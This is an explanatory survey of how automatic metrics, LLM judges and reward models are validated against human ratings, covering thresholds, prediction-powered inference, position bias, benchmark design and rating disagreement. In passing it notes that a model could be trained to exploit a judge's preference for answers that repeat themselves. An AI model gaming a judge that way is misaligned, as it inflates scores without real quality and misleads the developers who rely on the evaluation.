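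Choosing a threshold is difficult because the best value can change from one test set to another. For an openly available reference-free version of MetricX-23, the best threshold was a predicted penalty of 3.57 on the 2023 data and 5.45 on the 2022 data. Applying the 2022 threshold to the 2023 data would have kept many more translations than was ideal. Perrella and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on as much rated data as possible, so that the quirks of one test set have less influence.

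When metrics were used to pick the best of 15 translations of each source text, the best metric, xCOMET, picked a translation the raters scored highest 43% of the time, and GEMBA-MQM was nearly as good. A random pick would be right at least 7% of the time, and more often when several translations tied for best. The top metrics' choices had an average penalty of about 2.5, compared with 0.67 for the raters' own choices. So the metrics usually missed the best translation but found one with only two or three minor errors. The 15 translations came from different systems, whereas developers usually pick from many candidates from one system, which may be harder to tell apart.

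### When a metric beats a small human study

All these results treat the human verdict as correct, but a developer who pays for a hundred ratings can also get the wrong answer. Wei and Jia (2021) compared the errors of human studies and metrics in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. They define true quality as the average of an unlimited number of human ratings, so a human study has no bias by definition. But it has high variance, because the average of a small sample can be far from the true average. A metric has low variance and some bias.

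Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B on a 100-point scale, and individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 ratings per system, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so B scores higher in about 39% of such studies. Suppose also that a metric underrates A, so that A would lead by only 0.5 points on unlimited text, and that the metric's standard error is 0.3 points. B then scores higher on the metric only 5% of the time. If the metric's bias were 1 point larger, A would trail by 0.5 points on unlimited text and B would score higher 95% of the time. Testing on more text would then make the wrong result more likely.

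Wei and Jia split a metric's observed error on a pair of systems into three parts:

observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- **Noise** is the chance that the human study used as the standard picks the wrong system.
- **Bias** is 1 if the metric would pick the wrong system on unlimited text, and 0 if it would pick the right one.
- **Variance** is the chance that the metric's choice on a real test set differs from its choice on unlimited text.

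The multipliers c₀ and c₁ can be negative because one mistake can hide another. For example, if the metric and the human study both pick the wrong system, the comparison counts the metric as right.

They estimated these parts by resampling the data from WMT's 2016 to 2019 tasks, which had 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English. The table gives averages as percentages, with the multipliers included. The human row shows a repeat of the WMT human evaluation with a new sample of the same size.

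| | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Almost all of the metrics' error was bias, so scoring more text would hardly have helped. On average, BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with 600 ratings per system. Its advantage over smaller studies was greatest for systems of similar quality, where a small human study is close to guessing. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a 1-point difference reliably would take at least 10,000 ratings, even if the annotator scored every translation perfectly. The five best Chinese–English systems at WMT in 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

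For summaries, the metrics were far worse. ROUGE was wrong on 29.6% of 136 pairs of systems, again almost entirely because of bias.

The figure of 600 ratings also depends on whose ratings count as correct. Wei and Jia used WMT's direct assessments, many of them by crowdworkers, and acknowledge that professional linguists notice different things. If crowdworkers consistently miss some kind of error, their preference still counts as correct in the calculation. The figure is also an average over pairs, so a developer with a single pair of systems can't tell whether it is among the 9% or so where BERTScore's bias favours the worse system.

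### Combining a metric with human ratings

A developer can get rid of the bias by using human ratings and metric scores together. Gao and colleagues adapted a method called prediction-powered inference for this purpose. People rate both systems' outputs on a random sample of L segments, and the metric scores those segments and U others. The estimated difference between the systems is

D = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

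H is the average difference in human scores on the rated segments. M_rated and M_unrated are the average differences in metric scores on the rated and unrated segments, and λ sets how much influence the metric has.

For example, suppose raters score system A 2 points above B on 100 segments. The metric scores A 5 points above B on those segments but only 3 points above B on 900 others, so the rated segments apparently favoured A. With λ = 0.4, the estimate of A's lead is 2 + 0.4 × (3 − 5) = 1.2 points.

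The estimate stays unbiased even if the metric is badly biased. Both sets of segments are random samples from the same pool, so the metric's average difference is the same in both, apart from chance. The term in brackets therefore averages zero over repeated samples. If the metric gave A an undeserved 10 points on every segment, both averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would not change.

This argument fails if the rated segments are not a random sample. WMT25 sent raters only the segments that the systems had translated most differently. The metric's average difference could well be larger on those segments than on the rest, in which case the bracket would not average zero.

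The best value of λ depends on how well the metric's differences track the raters' from segment to segment:

λ = Cov(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(m))

Here h and m are the human and metric differences on a segment. With this λ, the variance of the estimate is

Var(D) = (Var(h) / L) × (1 − r² × U/(L + U))

where r is the correlation between h and m. If r is 0.6 and there are many more unrated than rated segments, the variance falls by 36%, so 64 rated segments do the work of 100. If r is 0, λ is 0 and the developer is left with the ordinary human average. In practice, developers have to estimate λ from the same small sample, which can make the result look slightly more certain than it is.

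The prediction-powered saving ratio (PPSR) scores a metric by averaging r² over all pairs of systems. With three systems, and correlations of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2 for the three pairs, the PPSR is (0.49 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.26. Using the metric would reduce the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by about 26% on average.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on their six WMT datasets, each with 11 to 17 systems and over 1,000 segments, by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 segments with human ratings and 800 without. The prediction-powered 95% intervals that used GEMBA contained the difference in human scores over the full dataset close to 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for intervals from GEMBA's scores alone. The prediction-powered intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX did.

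In simulations with few rated segments, the standard test based on a normal distribution too often found differences that did not exist. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative, though it detects fewer real differences. They also recommend having people rate both systems on the same segments. Using different segments for each system increased the variance in nearly every case, and more than doubled it for human ratings alone on the three 2022 datasets.

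The saving ratio ignores the sign of r, so it does not measure agreement with raters. It also ignores the metric's average error. Suppose raters score A 1 point higher than B on average, and a metric's A-minus-B difference is 4 points lower than theirs on every segment. Its correlation is perfect and its ratio is 1, but on its own it would put B 3 points ahead. A high ratio therefore supports using a metric alongside human ratings, but not in place of them.

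### How much can a judge save?

These savings are limited when the system under test is as good as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the case where each output is either right or wrong and a language model judges which. They proved that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many outputs the judge labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones.

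Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge's labels are correct at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's outputs are. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so it is correct 90% of the time. ρ² is 0.44, so the judge saves at most 44% of the human labels. Another judge accepts 95% of answers at random. It is correct 86% of the time, but ρ is 0 and it saves no labels.

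High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that is correct on 85% of each system's outputs could overrate one system by up to 15 percentage points and underrate another by as much, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on the MMLU knowledge test, where it answers 79% of the questions correctly itself, and the ranking changed considerably.

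In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, adding the judge's yes-or-no labels helped more than doubling the number of human labels would only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no further reduced the number of human labels needed, but the total reduction stayed below half when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

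A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 20, instead of 2. But a program that accepted every answer would be correct as often as the model. A judge has to be more accurate than that program to save more than half of the labels, and this gets harder as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, the judge must be correct on more than 95% of its outputs.

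## Do these methods carry over to language-model judges and reward models?

The same statistics work for programs that score a chatbot's answers, but the test data are usually different. Language-model judges work like GEMBA, but some pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. A reward model is trained to predict which answer people prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers.

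Most benchmarks for judges and reward models use separate pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better, rather than WMT's grid of systems and segments. Often a checkable fact, rather than a human preference, determines which answer is better.

### Accuracy on pairs

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score r. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

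P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities. A reward model's scores for different prompts need not be comparable, so the natural test is grouped by item and measures how often the better answer to a prompt gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

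If C pairs are right, D are wrong and T are tied, a common formula gives ties half credit:

accuracy = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers. It counts a pair as correct if the weaker paper received more comments, and gives half credit for a tie. Random guessing therefore scores 50% on average, however often a system ties.

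When a judge compares two answers, its choice can also depend on which one comes first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeJudgeBench* that every judge they tested on coding tasks was sensitive to the order. Researchers often show each pair in both orders, but they combine the two verdicts in different ways. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages the two results. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, count a pair as right only if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, treat conflicting verdicts as a tie.

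The table applies these rules to four invented judges, and adds the option of leaving conflicting verdicts out.

| Judge | Average of both orders | JudgeBench's rule | Conflicts are ties with half credit | Conflicts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 60% of pairs, picks the first answer on the rest | 80% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | undefined |
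| Always picks the longer answer, when length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tan and colleagues compare their results with a chance level of 50%, which is right for a judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference. A judge that guesses afresh each time would get 25%, or 33% if it also declared a tie a third of the time. JudgeLM-7B scored 25% and Claude 3 Haiku 33%, about what guessing would give, so these scores are not evidence that either judge does worse than guessing.

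Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges as how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points even though it almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, so running a judge several times does not reveal position bias. A judge with a low bias figure can still be inconsistent, because one that favours the first answer on half the prompts and the second on the other half would have a bias of zero.

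Some researchers report Cohen's κ (kappa) instead of accuracy. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons in MT-Bench but had a κ of only 0.51. They attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain this one, because 84.9% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties, whereas κ apparently includes them, so a judge that rarely declares ties would score much worse on κ than on agreement.

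### How the benchmarks are made

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. It contains 350 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same hard question in mathematics, coding, reasoning or general knowledge. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the answers were checked before they were paired. Because both answers come from the same model, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

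In tests with a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the reasoning model o3-mini 80.9%, while five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the same questions itself, so it was barely better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Scores also depended on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs made from its own.

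These scores are now out of date. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for only one verdict per pair, which is easier than JudgeBench's own rule. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the same test. Even so, the best judges have nearly solved the benchmark.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Most of their roughly 1,900 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The table shows how they decided which answers were correct and gives the percentage scores of the best prompted judge and the best reward model in June 2025.

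| Domain | Prompts | How the label was decided | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding a certain letter | 55.3 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written criteria | 90.9 | 95.8 |
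| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Average | | | 77.2 | 76.7 |

The best models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a model must now score the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model scored the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The real drop from the format would be smaller, because all three comparisons share the same right answer.

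The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers and, unlike tie-calibrated accuracy, doesn't require choosing a tie threshold.

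Language models made the labels for factuality and safety, so judges that share those models' mistakes may score higher in those domains. Human preference labels can be unreliable because people can prefer a wrong answer that reads well. A judge's rank can also vary widely with the kind of label. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench.

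### Does a high score predict better training?

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful the model is. They had a chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best of the 16. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked.

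Then they trained the same chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The chatbot started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave poorer results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little, because they had been built from a different base model than the chatbot or trained on different prompts.

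A benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid bad reward models, but it can't reliably identify the best one for training. One possible reason, which Malik and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the chatbot has little to learn from. Training also shifts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and these may be of kinds that the benchmark never included. Translation developers have the same problem when they tune a system on a metric.

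The wrong statistic can mislead even when a judge is used only to pick the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the standard over all answers to 5,000 prompts. When it chose among four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, as with the sentinel metrics in translation, and the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge also gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. In a test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

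### Good on pairs, wrong about systems

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show whether a judge ranks whole systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system A's answer on 55 of 100 prompts and system B's on the other 45. Two judges could be equally accurate on these pairs but rank the systems differently, depending on which pairs they get wrong.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins that the judge gives to B | 10 of 55 | 22 of 55 |
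| B's wins that the judge gives to A | 0 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 90% | 60% |
| A's win rate according to the judge | 45% | 51% |

Judge 1 is much more accurate but picks the wrong system, because all its errors hurt A. Judge 2 makes errors at the same rate for both systems, so most of them cancel. If a judge is right with probability a on every pair, and A's true win rate is w, the judge's expected win rate for A is

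0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

For any a above 0.5, random errors shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. Judge 2 reduces a lead of 5 points to 1 point, so establishing the lead with Judge 2 would take about 25 times as many prompts as with a judge that makes no errors.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges. Forty came from combining ten language models with four ways of asking for a judgement, and the other eight were reward models. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The study then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous systems.

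The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a Kendall's τ of 0.83. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. These figures are probably a little too high because Gera and colleagues list only the best-performing combination of scoring method and way of combining scores for each model. Judges that did better on the first RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems.

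One measure of a judge's bias towards a system is the system's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to people, averaged over opponents. If people prefer a system to three opponents 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and the judge does so 75%, 60% and 45% of the time, the bias is (15 + 10 + 5)/3 = 10 percentage points.

Many judges also produced more extreme win rates than people did, for instance above 90% where people's was about 80%. This overrates strong systems and underrates weak ones without changing their order. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each judge's win rates and measured bias relative to that curve. Random errors by individual human voters may explain part of the effect, since they would pull human win rates towards 50%.

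After this correction, most judges still strongly favoured Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which humans ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to rank the systems less accurately (the correlation between bias variation and ranking accuracy was −0.56). Gera and colleagues found no consistent tendency for models to favour their own answers.

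JuStRank's judges and voters saw different prompts, which is a weakness even though the two sets were meant to be similar. In November 2026, Han and Kim avoided this by having judges compare the same answers that people had voted on, in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems (36 pairs).

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (κ) | System ranking (τ) | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
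|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Two judges ranked the systems well despite low agreement with people on single contests. The κ was low partly because Han and Kim removed the contests that people had tied but let the judges declare ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. GPT-6 Luna's errors did not cancel out, and it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. The smaller Claude model did better than the two larger ones, which shows that its preferences were closer to the voters', not that its verdicts were more often correct.

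Developers without human votes often check one judge's conclusion with a second judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of systems that people clearly separated. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 right, and requiring them to agree changed nothing because they made the same error. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but gave a conclusion for only 8 pairs.

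### Rankings by correctness

When questions have a correct answer, researchers can compare a judge's ranking of systems with their ranking by accuracy. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) did this by turning five well-known benchmarks into questions with free-form answers. A judge compared the models' answers in pairs, and the models were ranked by Elo ratings, a method from chess, based on its verdicts. This ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy ranking. With a weak judge, pairwise comparison worked much better than grading answers one at a time.

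The result is surprising because in most pairs both answers were correct or both were wrong, so irrelevant preferences could have affected the judge's choices. Such preferences may do little harm, however. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and B 60%, independently of each other. Only A is right on 28% of questions, only B on 12%, and on the other 60% they are both right or both wrong. A judge that recognises correct answers and otherwise picks at random gives A a win rate of 28 + 30 = 58%. If the judge instead prefers B's style on 60% of the questions where both are right or both are wrong, A still wins 28 + 24 = 52%. The ranking would reverse only if the judge preferred B on more than about 63% of those questions.

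*Correct Looks Better* found that judges had one such preference, for answers that repeated themselves after giving the final result. This preference had a small overall effect on the rankings, but a developer could increase that effect by training a model to exploit it. Closely matched models are also easier to misrank, since fewer questions separate them. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of judges should use systems close in capability, because developers usually need to compare such systems.

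### Expert preferences in long answers

Many tasks have no single correct answer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write long, referenced reports on computer science questions. A language-model judge scores how much of the expected content a report covers, how relevant its paragraphs are, and two aspects of its citations. The overall score is the average of these four scores.

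Experts compared reports from six systems on 200 questions, with two experts judging each of the 600 pairs. The two gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of the pairs when a tie called by just one of them counts as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving those cases half credit raises the figure to 82.9%. Half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. Either way, how ties are counted matters more here than most differences between judges.

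The benchmark's scores correlated with expert preferences at τ = 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for single reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the system-level τ to 0.70. Experts liked Elicit's reports less than the judge did, possibly because the researchers had reformatted them. But dropping a system for that reason can hide the metric's own mistakes, as dropping outliers can in translation.

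Hwang and colleagues also found that overall preferences are a poor test of the separate scores. In a smaller study, the judge's score for content coverage agreed with experts' overall preferences on 25% of pairs and with their coverage ratings on 58%. The judge agreed with experts' preferences on 65% of pairs when the question was near the experts' field, and on 57% when the experts had written the question about their own research. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. But the two groups had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

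### What if people disagree?

When experts disagree, it is unclear what a language-model judge should agree with. Rater noise in translation affects the scores in the same way, but people may disagree about chatbot answers because several verdicts are reasonable.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correlation: The Impact of Human Uncertainty*, compared how well language-model judges agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other, grouping items by how consistent the human labels were. When many items had inconsistent labels, the judges seemed to match the human majority at least as well as people matched each other. As the share of consistently labelled items rose, the judges' agreement with people fell well below the agreement among people.

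Uncertain items can hide a judge's errors. Suppose people always agree with each other on clear items and agree half the time on unclear ones, while a judge agrees with them on 80% of clear items and half of the unclear ones. If half the items are clear, people agree with each other 75% of the time and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time. If only a tenth are clear, the gap narrows to 55% against 53%, although the judge is no better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human uncertainty. For matters of opinion, they compare the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's instead of using a single majority label.

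Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, object to asking raters for only one label. A joke, for example, might reasonably be labelled either "harmful" or "not harmful". If human raters and a judge all accept both labels, but the raters tend to choose "not harmful" and the judge tends to choose "harmful", they will appear to disagree. Guerdan and colleagues let raters mark every label they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual single-label method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with these fuller ratings.

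Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, report agreement with human ratings on a different scale. They train a simple model to predict the ratings from a metric's scores, then measure its accuracy on new data. The scale runs from the accuracy of always guessing the average rating to the agreement among people. They tested 32 metrics on texts rewritten in another author's style, in ten languages. Language-model judges correlated much more strongly with the human ratings than simpler metrics did, but after this calibration, the simpler metrics predicted the style ratings at least as well.

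Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask a more practical question in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*: could a language model replace one of the people? Their test needs at least three human annotators and a modest sample of items that they have all labelled:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. If they are equally close, both get credit.
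3. Test whether the model's share of credit is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, if the annotator gets credit on 85% of items and ε is 0.1, the model has to score significantly above 75%. Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. Some models passed on some datasets, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. The prompt also affected the results.

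A model passes more easily when the annotators agree poorly with each other, so the result depends on the choice of annotators as well as on the model. The test also does not take into account which system wrote each answer, so a model could pass and still misrank systems, just as Judge 1 misranked them despite 90% accuracy.
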